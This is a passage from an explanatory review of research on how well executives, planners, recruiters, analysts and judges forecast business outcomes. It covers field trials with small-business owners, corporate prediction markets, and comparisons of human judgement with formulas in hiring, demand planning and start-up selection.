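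Many finance chiefs answered the survey repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could check whether they learned from their misses. After a miss, they widened their next range by 2 points on average, from a starting width of 12.3. At that rate, a finance chief would need about 14 misses to reach the historical width. But the first miss added 3 points, and by the ninth the ranges no longer widened. Those who had been most overprecise in their first four forecasts widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least overprecise.

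Boutros and colleagues show that a consistent reasoner who started out too sure would behave this way. Someone convinced that the market rarely moves more than a few points will treat a crash as a fluke and change little. Executives can also learn the wrong lesson from a hit. In an early draft of *Managerial Recalibration*, Boutros, Graham and Harvey (2018) reported that executives narrowed their ranges after the return had landed inside them, even though ranges that narrow catch about a third of returns by luck.

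A finance chief can do the job well without predicting the stock market, but those who are overprecise about the market also seem to be overprecise at work. Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for market returns also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, and investment rose in the years after such a finance chief took office. The researchers do not claim that the finance chief caused the rise, since a company planning to expand may look for a confident one.

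### Owners who were paid to be right

Executives' knowledge of their own business should make forecasting easier. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, tested this by working with an American payments company that could see its customers' sales. Between 2019 and 2024 they surveyed 6,594 firms in ten rounds and collected 18,060 forecasts of how much money each firm would take through the payments company over the next three months. The firms were about the same size as American employers generally, with a median of two employees, and nearly all the respondents were founders or chief executives. Respondents received a fee for answering and a prize, initially $25, if their forecast came within 10% of the actual figure.

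Only 18% of the forecasts did. In the one round where the researchers asked owners to estimate their chance of winning, the average was 63%.

The researchers measured error as

error = (forecast − actual) / average of forecast and actual,

which keeps tiny firms from producing enormous percentages. The average error was +16.3%, which corresponds to forecasting about $118,000 and taking $100,000. The average forecast was too high in all ten rounds, including those during the pandemic, though the size of the excess varied from 4% to 35%. The payments company handled only about 60% of the typical firm's revenue, so owners might have been confused about which sales to count, but firms that took nearly all their money through it were almost as optimistic.

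Owners were also overprecise. In the later rounds they listed three or five possible sales figures, with a probability for each. These answers implied a variance of sales about half the true variance, and 39.4% of the actual figures fell outside the owner's range. The answers were still informative, since owners who listed a wide spread of figures made larger errors.

A hit rate of 18% could just mean that small firms' sales are hard to predict. A shop with two employees may lose a fifth of its revenue when one customer leaves. So the researchers compared the owners with a simple formula, which predicts that next quarter's sales will equal last quarter's. Owners who had received no special help won 17.4% of the time, and the formula would have won about 1.9 percentage points more often. The formula's low score shows that luck matters a great deal here, but the owners still did slightly worse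 than the formula even though they knew about orders, new products and the season.

Optimism is the owners' most obvious mistake, but it accounts for very little of their inaccuracy. Their average squared error was 0.812, of which average optimism contributed 0.163², or about 0.027. Lowering every forecast by 0.163 would therefore remove only about 3% of the squared error. The rest comes from individual owners forecasting far too high or far too low.

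### Four attempts to improve the forecasts

Bloom and his co-authors then ran four trials, each testing a different explanation for the errors. Owners might have been using stale information, not trying, lacking practice, or failing to think about unlikely outcomes. In each round of a trial, the researchers randomly chose which owners received the treatment.

| Trial | What the treated owners did or received | Share within 10% | Average optimism |
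|---|---|---|---|
| Sales data | Looked up last quarter's sales on the payments company's website just before forecasting | up 2.0 points, from 17.2% | down 3.7 points, from 11.0% |
| Rewards | Were offered a prize of between $0 and $400 | up 0.9 points per $100, from 16.1% | down 1.9 points per $100, from 10.9% |
| Practice | Forecast the sales of up to ten invented companies, seeing a model answer after each | no detectable change | no detectable change |
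| Scenarios | Listed their lowest to highest possible sales, with probabilities, before forecasting instead of after | no detectable change | no detectable change |

Looking up the sales data was the most useful treatment and cut the squared error by about a seventh, mainly by preventing the wildest forecasts. It added 45 seconds to the survey, and the researchers estimate the extra prize money at about $300 per hour spent looking. The data were always free and a few clicks away, but owners who had looked them up in one round did no better in the next.

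Owners offered larger prizes for accuracy spent longer on their forecasts, about 110 seconds for prizes of $300 or more against 50 seconds for no prize. Average optimism almost vanished when the prize was above $200, so some owners seem to have known that their usual forecasts were too high. They may keep them high to motivate themselves or their staff. Surveys that don't pay for accuracy therefore probably overstate executives' optimism. But larger prizes left the squared error unchanged, because trying harder did not help owners tell whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

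The practice trial had the most discouraging result. Owners practised on invented companies, and the model answer put about half the weight on the last quarter and a sixth on each of the three before it. Their errors roughly halved between the first exercise and the last, so they did learn the technique, but minutes later they forecast their own sales no better than anyone else. Perhaps they thought a rule for invented companies did not apply to a business they knew so well.

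The scenarios trial was smaller, so its result is less certain. Listing scenarios lowered the chance of winning by an estimated 0.6 points, but the margin of error includes gains of up to 2.5 points, more than the gain from the sales data. The practice trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.8 points.

The researchers also asked 53 people, mostly academics and doctoral students in economics, to predict the results. The respondents expected 46.8% of the owners' forecasts to win and thought practice and scenarios would help most, raising that share by 10.9 and 9.3 points respectively. The researchers say they too had expected more from the trials.

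### Forecasts inside larger companies

Most large companies leave forecasting to specialists or finance staff, so their forecasts may avoid some of the faults found in those of small-business owners. Even within the survey of small firms, larger firms forecast more accurately, although they were no less optimistic.

Giustinelli and Rossi (2025), in *The Coherence Side of Rationality*, matched answers from the Duke survey with the companies' published accounts. Finance chiefs' errors in forecasting sales roughly cancelled out, but their forecasts of capital spending (on buildings and equipment) were too low.

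Giustinelli and Rossi traced this to the way finance chiefs seem to make a plan. Business textbooks offer five rules for turning a sales target into forecasts of everything else. The simplest extends each item's past growth, and the most elaborate links the items to each other. More than 80% of the 396 finance chiefs in the main sample gave forecasts close to what one of the five rules would produce. The most popular rule, which fitted about 40% of them best, has capital spending grow at the same rate as sales. Across listed American companies the relationship was quite different:

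growth in capital spending = 21.7% + 1.055 × growth in sales.

A company that aims for 5% more sales would forecast 5% more capital spending under the popular rule and about 27% more under this formula. Giustinelli and Rossi think the gap reflects the need to replace worn-out equipment as well as to expand. Part of the gap may come from averaging percentage changes. If a company's spending halves one year and doubles the next, its average growth rate is 25%, even though spending is back where it began.

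Companies whose finance chiefs' forecasts resembled the popular rule earned a return on assets 2 to 3 percentage points lower than those whose forecasts resembled the most elaborate rule. The gap was 5 to 6 points for the rule that extends past growth. Giustinelli and Rossi describe these as correlations and note that nobody asked the finance chiefs how they made their forecasts, so some may have reached similar figures another way. If most do follow a textbook rule, a company could get the same forecast from a spreadsheet, and the finance chief's skill would have to lie in knowing when to depart from the rule.

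Pressure inside a large company can also make forecasts worse. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Forecasting fails* describes a study by Eva Labro and two colleagues of a US Census survey in which managers at 24,000 factories predicted their shipments 18 months ahead. Actual shipments fell outside the range between the managers' lowest and highest forecasts 43% of the time. Managers predicted growth of 9.4% between 2015 and 2017, but actual growth was 4.2%. That shortfall alone is weak evidence of habitual optimism, because all the factories shared one national economy.

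Managers in companies with several factories gave narrower ranges than managers in companies with one, but their forecasts missed by 4.7 percentage points more. Labro attributes this to competition for money from headquarters, where admitting doubt makes a manager look weak. Like the economists who forecast for publicity, these managers may not be reporting what they believe.

### Company experts against employee markets

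One way round such pressure is to let many employees bet on the outcome. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, one unit of play money if a product launches on time, so a price of 0.7 implies a chance of about 70%. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate that they call Firm X. At all three, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the company's experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower.

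Ford provides the fairest test. The company has long employed experts to forecast weekly sales so that it can plan parts orders and production. For 13 weeks, employees traded contracts on the sales of six models or groups of models. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each expert forecast with the market price from just before that forecast came out. Most of the traders could not see the official forecast. The market's squared error was 25% lower than the expert's, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. With only 78 forecasts, a market no better than the expert would have produced a gap like that about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive at best.

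Google and Firm X had no official forecasts to compare with their markets' prices. Instead, whoever set up a market on something like the number of Gmail users asked an expert to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges. With five ranges, the expert was in effect giving each a 20% chance. Prices after a day of trading were more accurate than these implied forecasts, but the experts may have put little work into choosing the ranges.

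The markets did have biases, most notably optimism at Google. People who worked on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. Ford also ran markets on whether focus groups would like possible car features. Employees overrated the features they disagreed about, which almost never reached the required level of interest. At Google and in Ford's sales markets, the biases faded over time as experienced traders bet against them.

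Some of the forecasts also changed what happened. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders thought the hire was unlikely. An executive joked at a company meeting about "the lack of brown-nosing", announced a revised plan and said the hire should happen in the coming quarter, which it did. A forecast that leads people to prevent the failure it predicts will later be scored as a mistake.

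The experts may have been skilled even though the markets forecast more accurately. A market price is much like an average of the traders' opinions, and the records of professional economists show that averages are hard to beat. Perhaps no single trader at Ford could have forecast better than the company's expert.

There is some evidence of skill among individual traders. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that, among people with the same amount of experience, those with higher past returns traded more and earned higher returns later. Some of this may reflect speed more than judgement. At Ford and Firm X, the organisers chose an opening price at which a computer would trade, so the first person to notice an obviously wrong price could make an easy profit.

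These three companies ran some of the largest markets the researchers knew of, so the sample would not have included a company whose market failed in its first month. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the wider record of corporate markets as mixed.

### Why some companies forecast better than others

If forecasting sales takes skill, the same companies should be consistently accurate. The small American firms do repeat their errors. A firm that overshot by 10 points in one round overshot by about 2.6 points more than other firms in the next. Among the 457 firms that answered at least eight times, the average error was 37% too low at the 10th percentile and 51% too high at the 90th. Differences between firms accounted for 30.1% of the variation in errors.

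Some of that share is luck, because fitting an average to each of 457 firms, with about nine forecasts apiece, would account for roughly 11% of the variation even if the firms did not really differ. The standard correction reduces the share from 30.1% to about 21%, which is still a substantial lasting difference between firms.

But the direction of the error lasts, and this is more like a bad habit than a skill. Using the corrected figure, the reliability of an average over eight forecasts is about 68%. If an owner has overshot by an average of 40% over those eight forecasts, in a group that overshoots by 16% on average, the best guess is that the next forecast will overshoot by about 32%. A bank that had kept the owner's past forecasts could adjust the next one accordingly.

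Lasting differences in accuracy are harder to interpret, because some businesses are much easier to forecast. Suppose that one owner lets offices on long leases and another sells wedding dresses, and that their quarterly changes in revenue have standard deviations of 5% and 40%. If both simply repeat last quarter's figure, the landlord will come within 10% about 95% of the time and the dress seller about 20% of the time. The landlord would keep looking like the better forecaster even though their judgement was the same. A fair comparison would measure each owner's forecasts against those of a formula fitted to the same business.

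Another solution is to give everyone the same thing to forecast. The practice trial did this by accident, since the owners all saw the same set of invented companies. Owners who had been more accurate about their own sales in earlier rounds were also more accurate about the invented companies. Their accuracy can't have come entirely from running predictable businesses, though it may reflect care as much as insight.

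British evidence supports this. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) used official surveys of more than 20,000 firms from 2017 and 2020. Each firm received a management score between 0 and 1 for how systematically it tracked its performance, set targets and rewarded results. It also forecast its own sales and the growth of the British economy. The average sales forecast error was 17.4 points, and firms at the 90th percentile of management score had errors 3.5 points smaller than firms at the 10th. The gap was about 4.3 points after allowing for the firm's size, age, industry and ownership, its managers' education and how erratic its sales had been over the past five years. This makes it less likely that well-managed firms forecast better only because their sales were easier to predict.

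Every firm faced the same economy, so the forecasts of national growth are a cleaner test. The average error was 5.9 points. The best-managed firms were again more accurate, but only by 0.28 points, and by about half that after similar adjustments.

Even this small advantage may not last. Well-managed firms expected higher growth than the others. The surveys took place after the Brexit vote and during the pandemic, when firms in general were too pessimistic about the economy, so firms that were more optimistic than average were also more accurate. In a year when most firms expected too much growth, the same optimism would have made them less accurate. Two surveys are too few to tell better judgement from optimism that happened to be right at the time.

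The well-managed firms also gave narrower ranges for their own sales, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these firms knew they forecast well. After the adjustments the difference was small, about 3% of the average stated uncertainty, and in forecasts of the national economy it was no longer statistically significant.

The British researchers call all these results correlations, because they observed which firms had good management but did not change it. Tracking orders and costs closely may well improve forecasts. But a firm might also have made a lucky forecast some years ago, hired at the right moment, prospered, and then been able to afford the systems that earn a high score. The researchers say they cannot rule out that some firms did well by acting sensibly on lucky forecasts. A trial that improved management at some firms and followed their forecasts would help to settle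 the question. The American trials changed much smaller things, and their effects disappeared by the next round.

Boards need to know whether good forecasters also make good decisions. Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues (2013) found that managers who published better earnings forecasts also made better acquisitions and capital investments. That too is a correlation, and a stable business could make both easier. But executives make far more forecasts than acquisitions. A chief executive who predicts the quarterly sales of five divisions will have 100 scored forecasts after five years, but might make only 20 large decisions in that time. If the divisions' sales rise and fall together, the forecasts are worth fewer than 100 separate tests.

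## Managers' judgement against formulas in routine decisions

Some business decisions recur hundreds of times a year. Recruiters fill vacancies, planners forecast next month's sales of each product, and underwriters price insurance policies. The records of such decisions are long enough to compare people's judgement with a formula that uses the same facts. A formula is a tougher benchmark than a coin toss, and more practical, because the company could use it in place of the person's judgement.

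The psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison famous with a 1954 book. He reviewed about 20 studies, on questions such as which students would do well, and found that the formula was at least as accurate as the expert in nearly all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the facts of a case, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a prediction. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, later pooled many more studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

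### Choosing people

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 17 studies of hiring, promotion and university admission. With one partial exception, they used only comparisons in which the experts had all the information that went into the formula, and often more. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and what happened, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

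| What they predicted | Experts | Formula | Formula, applied to new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Student grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last column is the fairest to the experts because it corrects for an advantage the formula gets from being tested on the people used to set its weights. Those weights fit chance patterns in that group as well as lasting ones, so the formula will do a little worse on the next group. After the correction, the formula keeps a clear lead on job performance but no longer leads on advancement.

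Suppose a firm hires the top 30% of its applicants, and half of all applicants would do the job well. Given the gap in predicting job performance, and if scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people the experts choose will do well, compared with about 70% of those the formula chooses and 50% of those hired at random. The evidence is limited, since the job performance result rests on nine samples and the training result on two.

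Kuncel and his co-authors think the main reason for the gap is that experts are inconsistent. An expert may give work history a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, and in most studies this variation turns out to be error rather than insight. Researchers can work out how much weight an expert has given to test scores, interviews and so on in past judgements, and build a formula from those weights. The formula usually predicts better than the expert. Experts are better at collecting information, such as by rating an interview, than at combining it. Even so, according to Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), people who select staff and students seldom use formulas.

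### Adjusting the computer's forecast

In most companies that make or distribute goods, software forecasts each product's sales from past sales, and planners then change the figures they disagree with. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts, with the outcomes, from four companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a retailer, a food manufacturer, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Planners at the food manufacturer changed 91% of the software's forecasts. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

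Outside the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The benefit came mostly from large changes, especially large reductions. Small changes had little effect and sometimes made the forecasts worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need a good reason to risk a large change, such as news that a customer has left, but make many small changes to show they are doing something.

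Planners' increases to the software's forecasts did much worse than their reductions. More than a third of the increases raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the planners had made only reductions, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

That figure probably overstates the harm, because percentage errors weigh high forecasts more heavily than low ones. A forecast of 300 for a product that sells 100 is wrong by 200%, but a forecast of 100 for a product that sells 300 is wrong by only 67%. Reductions may also look better than they are. If a planner cuts a forecast and the company then stocks less, sales may match the low forecast only because the product ran out. Neither problem explains why so many increases went the wrong way, though.

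By increasing forecasts, the retailer's planners raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not what customers would probably buy, so it would be unfair to score their figures as sales forecasts. They had never defined what they were forecasting, a mistake other managers could easily have made.

### Forecast value added

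Companies measure what these changes are worth by calculating

forecast value added = error before the change − error after the change.

A positive figure means the change helped. Suppose a planner changes four forecasts in a month. The first is Fildes and Goodwin's example of a change in the wrong direction, and the other three are invented.

| Reason for the change | Software | Planner | Actual sales | Software's error | Planner's error | Value added |
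|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects strong demand | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| Large customer has left | 400 | 250 | 270 | 130 | 20 | +110 |
| Figure looks a bit low | 300 | 310 | 295 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Price promotion | 500 | 600 | 560 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| Total | | | | 215 | 145 | +70 |

The planner's changes improved the forecasts overall, but only because of the one made for the customer who left. The other three together made the forecasts worse by 40 units. A company that knew only the total could not tell whether to encourage this planner to make more changes or fewer, so it also needs a record of the reasons for each change. In a survey that Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies claimed to keep such a record, but none of the four companies they visited did so effectively.

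The same calculation works for every stage of a forecast. *Overview of Forecast Value Added* (2024) describes how companies use it to judge what sales, marketing, finance and other departments contribute.

The largest recent field evidence comes from *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in the same way. Planners' changes to the software's forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, though the results varied between studies. Random changes would improve slightly fewer than half, because about half would go in the wrong direction and some of the rest would overshoot. So planners seem to have useful information that the software lacks, but they waste much of it.

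Comparing planners with one another is harder. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts sales of medicines, would store the software's forecast, the changed forecast and the published one so that users can score each one. It also warns that managers may give the difficult cases to particular reviewers, who would then look worse than they are. Value added partly corrects for this, because it compares each planner with the software on the same products. But it can overrate planners who have difficult products, where the software leaves more room for improvement. A company that wants to rank its planners should assign products to them at random.

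### Overruling a job test

A planner's forecast and the software's can both be checked against the same sales figure, but in hiring nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a way to study recruiters despite this, using data from 15 firms that employed people in simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire anyone.

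The researchers mainly looked at how long people stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Locations introduced the hiring test at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then measured how often each recruiter overruled the test. They counted an exception for every pair in which a recruiter hired one applicant over a better-rated one, and divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose a recruiter has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and a yellow. Choosing the yellow over the three remaining greens makes three exceptions. The worst possible choice, two reds and a yellow, would have made 19, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average rate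 in the data was 22%.

Researchers compared recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, and found that those who overruled a hiring test at a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If recruiters overruled the test only when they had spotted something it missed, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed longer. Because the comparison is between recruiters, it does not require knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

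Hoffman and colleagues also partly filled in the missing outcomes with applicants whom a recruiter had passed over but the same firm hired a month or more later. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, which could be chance. These later hires may not be typical of everyone passed over. They might be weaker, since no other employer had taken them, or stronger, since a recruiter eventually chose them.

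The researchers also tested two other explanations. Recruiters might have hired yellow applicants only because every green applicant had turned the job down, which would look like overruling the test. The data do not include job offers, but the result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Recruiters might also have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. But at six firms with data on output per hour, people hired by recruiters who made more exceptions were no more productive.

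The firms did not randomly choose which recruiters could overrule the test, so some recruiters may have had weaker applicants rated green than their colleagues did. The result also doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake, since a recruiter who overrules the test twice a year may be right both times. The jobs were simple and done alone, and the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired. Managers may have more useful knowledge when the work is complex or when they see how their choices turn out.

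### Which inventions reach the market

Experts did better against formulas at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, which advised inventors for a fee. Its analysts, mostly engineers, rated each idea on 37 features, such as likely profit and development risk, as very good, moderate or a critical flaw. They then used their judgement to give an overall grade, from A (recommended) to E (stop), and agreed it with colleagues. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, followed up 559 ideas assessed there between 1989 and 1993. About 71% of the ideas graded A reached the market, compared with 24% of those graded B, 20% of Cs, 4% of Ds and 1% of Es.

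The share of correct predictions is a poor benchmark when nearly everything fails. If grades A to C count as predictions of success, the analysts were right 78.9% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 89.3% of the time, because only 60 of the ideas reached the market, but it would have been no use to an inventor. The analysts picked out 45 of those 60.

Åstebro and Koehler built one formula to imitate the analysts and another to predict outcomes directly from the ratings. On the same 559 ideas, both were about as accurate as the analysts. On 465 later ideas, the analysts were right 81.1% of the time and the formulas 72.0% and 66.2%. Part of the analysts' advantage probably came from pessimism. They had begun giving good grades much less often, which raises the share of correct predictions when nine ideas in ten fail. They identified only 14 of the 40 successes among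 the later ideas.

For 56 of the original ideas, the analysts' forecasts differed from those of the formula modelled on their judgements. About one in ten of these ideas succeeded, whichever forecast was more optimistic, so the analysts did not improve their forecasts by departing from their usual pattern. Their advice may have influenced what inventors did, though Åstebro and Koehler cite later work that found this effect to be small.

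*The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) had described the analysts' method with an even simpler rule, which counts an idea's good and bad features separately and bases the forecast on the two totals. Such a rule might predict success for any idea with enough good features and at most one or two bad ones. The paper's rule reproduced 91.8% of the analysts' correct forecasts and predicted 86.0% of outcomes correctly on later ideas. Again, always predicting failure might have scored about as well, so the more interesting result is that two totals could replace most of the analysts' final step. Someone still had to rate the 37 features, which was most of the work.

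### When colleagues disagree

Formulas have the advantage of giving the same answer every time. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) tested how far professionals fall short of this with "noise audits" at two financial companies. Managers prepared realistic cases, and about 70 professionals at one company and 50 at the other each spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. Nobody told them that the exercise was about consistency. For every pair of people who had assessed the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. Figures of $600 and $1,000, for example, would give 400/800, or 50%.

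Executives had expected professionals judging the same case to differ by 5% to 10%. The average gap was 48% at one company and 60% at the other. Among people with at least five years' experience it was 46% and 62%, so experience did not help. The researchers did not state the professionals' occupations, but other reports describe an audit at an insurance company. *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the median gap there was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters.

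Even without knowing the right answers, we can tell that these professionals made large errors. The two errors in the example add up to exactly $400 if the right figure is between $600 and $1,000, and to more if it is outside that range. So the two people are wrong by at least $200 on average. In the same way, an average gap of 48% means that the typical error was at least 24% of the typical assessment.

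This limits the skill of a group, but any one member might still be excellent. In the example, the person who said $1,000 may have been exactly right, and a company would have to follow the outcomes to find out. When the same person judges the same case differently on two occasions, however, the limit applies to that person. If someone judges the same cases twice and the two sets of judgements have a correlation of r, neither set can have a correlation with the truth of more than about √r, provided that the random errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Kahneman and colleagues cite pathologists whose two readings of the same biopsies had a correlation of 0.61, which limits the correlation of either reading with the truth to about 0.78.

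Agreement among experts does not prove skill. Every underwriter in an office may charge too little for flood insurance because they all learned from the same boss. The company would lose money even though an audit would find no noise in their prices.

Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a simple formula that companies can build without data on outcomes. The company chooses six to eight facts that clearly matter, such as a borrower's assets and debts, and gives them equal weight. Such formulas are often about as accurate as statistical models. A company could also average several people's separate judgements, which cancels out some of their errors, as it does with economists' forecasts.

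### What managers know that formulas do not

Managers often reply that they have information the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula might correctly give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The planner who cut a forecast after a customer left had the same kind of reason to override the formula.

Many comparisons of experts and formulas give both the same information, so they cannot show whether experts' private knowledge improves decisions. The people in the studies of planners and recruiters were free to use anything they knew, so those studies do test this. Private knowledge helped planners most when it led them to reduce a forecast by a large amount. Among recruiters, the harm from overruling the test for poor reasons outweighed any benefit from private knowledge.

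A manager who predicts less accurately than a formula can still add useful information. In the hiring studies, the experts' predictions of job performance had a correlation of 0.28 with the results, and the formula's had a correlation of 0.44. If the experts' predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 with the formula's, the best combination of the two would reach about 0.48. If that correlation were 0.6, the combination would stay at about 0.44, and the experts would add almost nothing. The useful test is therefore whether adding the manager's judgement to the formula improves the prediction, not which of the two is more accurate alone.

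A company can run this test on its own sales forecasts if it stores the software's figure before the planner changes it. It can also check whether the planner adds judgement or only information. If the software does as well as the planner once it has the dates of promotions, the planner was contributing only those dates, which are useful but could come from a shared calendar.

In hiring or lending, the company would have to give up some control. Whenever a recruiter preferred an applicant the test rated yellow to one it rated green, the company could toss a coin to choose between them. It would then see how both kinds of choice turned out, and recruiters could still use any private knowledge. It would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% staying six months, whichever group did better. The recruiters whom Hoffman and colleagues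 studied made about 200 hires each on average, most of them presumably undisputed, so the company could test its recruiters as a group but not individually.

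## Predictions of ventures, advertisements and product changes recorded in advance

Once people know an outcome, they tend to overrate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also mention their correct predictions more often than their wrong ones. Researchers can remove both problems by collecting every prediction before anyone knows the result and deciding in advance how to score it. A weaker design hides known results from the judges, which prevents hindsight bias but still lets the researchers choose which cases to include.

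A prediction recorded in advance can still affect the result, as when a venture capitalist's backing helps a start-up succeed. The studies of start-ups that best avoid this problem use ratings that the founders never saw.

### Mentors who volunteered in private

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a mentoring service for students, staff and alumni who want to start companies. When a venture joins, a staff member writes a short summary in a standard form and sends it to all the mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Mentors who would like to work with the venture reply privately. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) treated these replies as ratings of 537 ventures by 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products,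 consumer web and mobile services, or business software.

Scott, Shu and Lubynsky's *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), an earlier version of the research, measures the effect in 652 ventures. About 144 mentors saw each summary and six volunteered to advise the venture. The founders never learned how many had volunteered, and the service aimed to give every venture a team of two to four, so popularity itself had little chance to help a venture succeed. Of the ventures, 22.4% earned regular revenue from their product. A venture with about four more volunteers than average was roughly 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so, after allowing for its industry, patents and stage of development. All of that advantage came from the most popular two fifths of ventures. The other three fifths did about equally well, however many mentors volunteered.

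The difference between sectors is uncertain. In the 2015 data, each extra percentage point of mentors who volunteered was associated with a 2.1-point higher chance of success in the research-heavy sectors (standard error 1.0) and a 0.9-point higher chance elsewhere (standard error 0.9). Only the first figure is statistically significant, but the gap between them is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the mentors may have judged ventures equally well in both groups. If the gap is real, the researchers' explanation is that a medical device company is tied to its invention, while a web company often drops its first idea. A mentor could then judge the web company's first idea correctly and still be wrong about the company.

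A single mentor's interest was a very weak signal. Ventures that a mentor wanted to work with were 1.8 percentage points more likely to earn revenue than those the mentor passed over. A mentor who volunteered for 30 ventures could expect about 7.3 successes, compared with 6.7 from picking at random. This probably understates the mentors' judgement, because nobody asked them for a forecast and many volunteered for whatever they found interesting.

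In the research-heavy sectors, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in other industries predicted success, while interest from specialists did not. But only about 30 specialists rated each venture, compared with 110 other mentors, and a smaller group gives a noisier average. When Scott and her co-authors divided the mentors more evenly, by whether they had any experience in the industry, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

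### Judges in a Nigerian competition

McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (2019) used a larger sample and judges whose job was to predict success. Nigeria's YouWiN! competition attracted 23,844 entrants in 2011. After a first screening and a training course, 4,517 submitted business plans, averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with local business experience spent 30 to 45 minutes on each anonymous plan and scored it out of 100.

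The organisers gave grants to the 480 top scorers and to 720 others chosen at random from the remaining semi-finalists. The grants averaged almost $50,000 and clearly helped, since 93.6% of winners were running a business three years later, compared with 58.4% of non-winners. McKenzie and Sansone therefore examined the two groups separately. Higher scores did not go with better survival, sales or profits in either group. Among winners, higher scores went with slightly more employees, but this link was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for grant size.

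The judges' failure to predict results is informative because the study had about 1,000 firms in each group. At that size, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so even a weak link between scores and results would probably have shown up. The study is weaker evidence on whether judges can reject hopeless plans, because the researchers followed few of the entrants who missed the semi-finals.

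One part of the scoring, the mark for the owner's ability to manage, predicted all four outcomes among non-winners, even after a correction for multiple comparisons, but it predicted none of them among winners. The mark for judges' overall impression was not significantly linked to success in either group. An outside team marked 204 of the plans again, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original. That is weak evidence of agreement, because two teams can have the same average while disagreeing about every plan.

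Formulas did a little better than the judges. McKenzie and Sansone fitted them to 80% of the firms and tested them on the rest. For non-winners, guessing that every firm would survive was right 58.8% of the time, and the judges' scores did not improve on that. A formula that used only the owner's score on an abstract reasoning test was right 67.1% of the time, as was a model that economists had built from several facts about the owner and the business. Three machine-learning methods that could use 566 facts were right between 60.2% and 66.2% of the time.

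The test group had only about 200 firms, so the reasoning test predicted correctly for about 18 more firms than a constant guess did. Although the test was the most accurate predictor, its scores were not recorded in advance. Interviewers gave the test in later surveys, not when people applied, and the researchers assumed that the scores would have been the same at the start.

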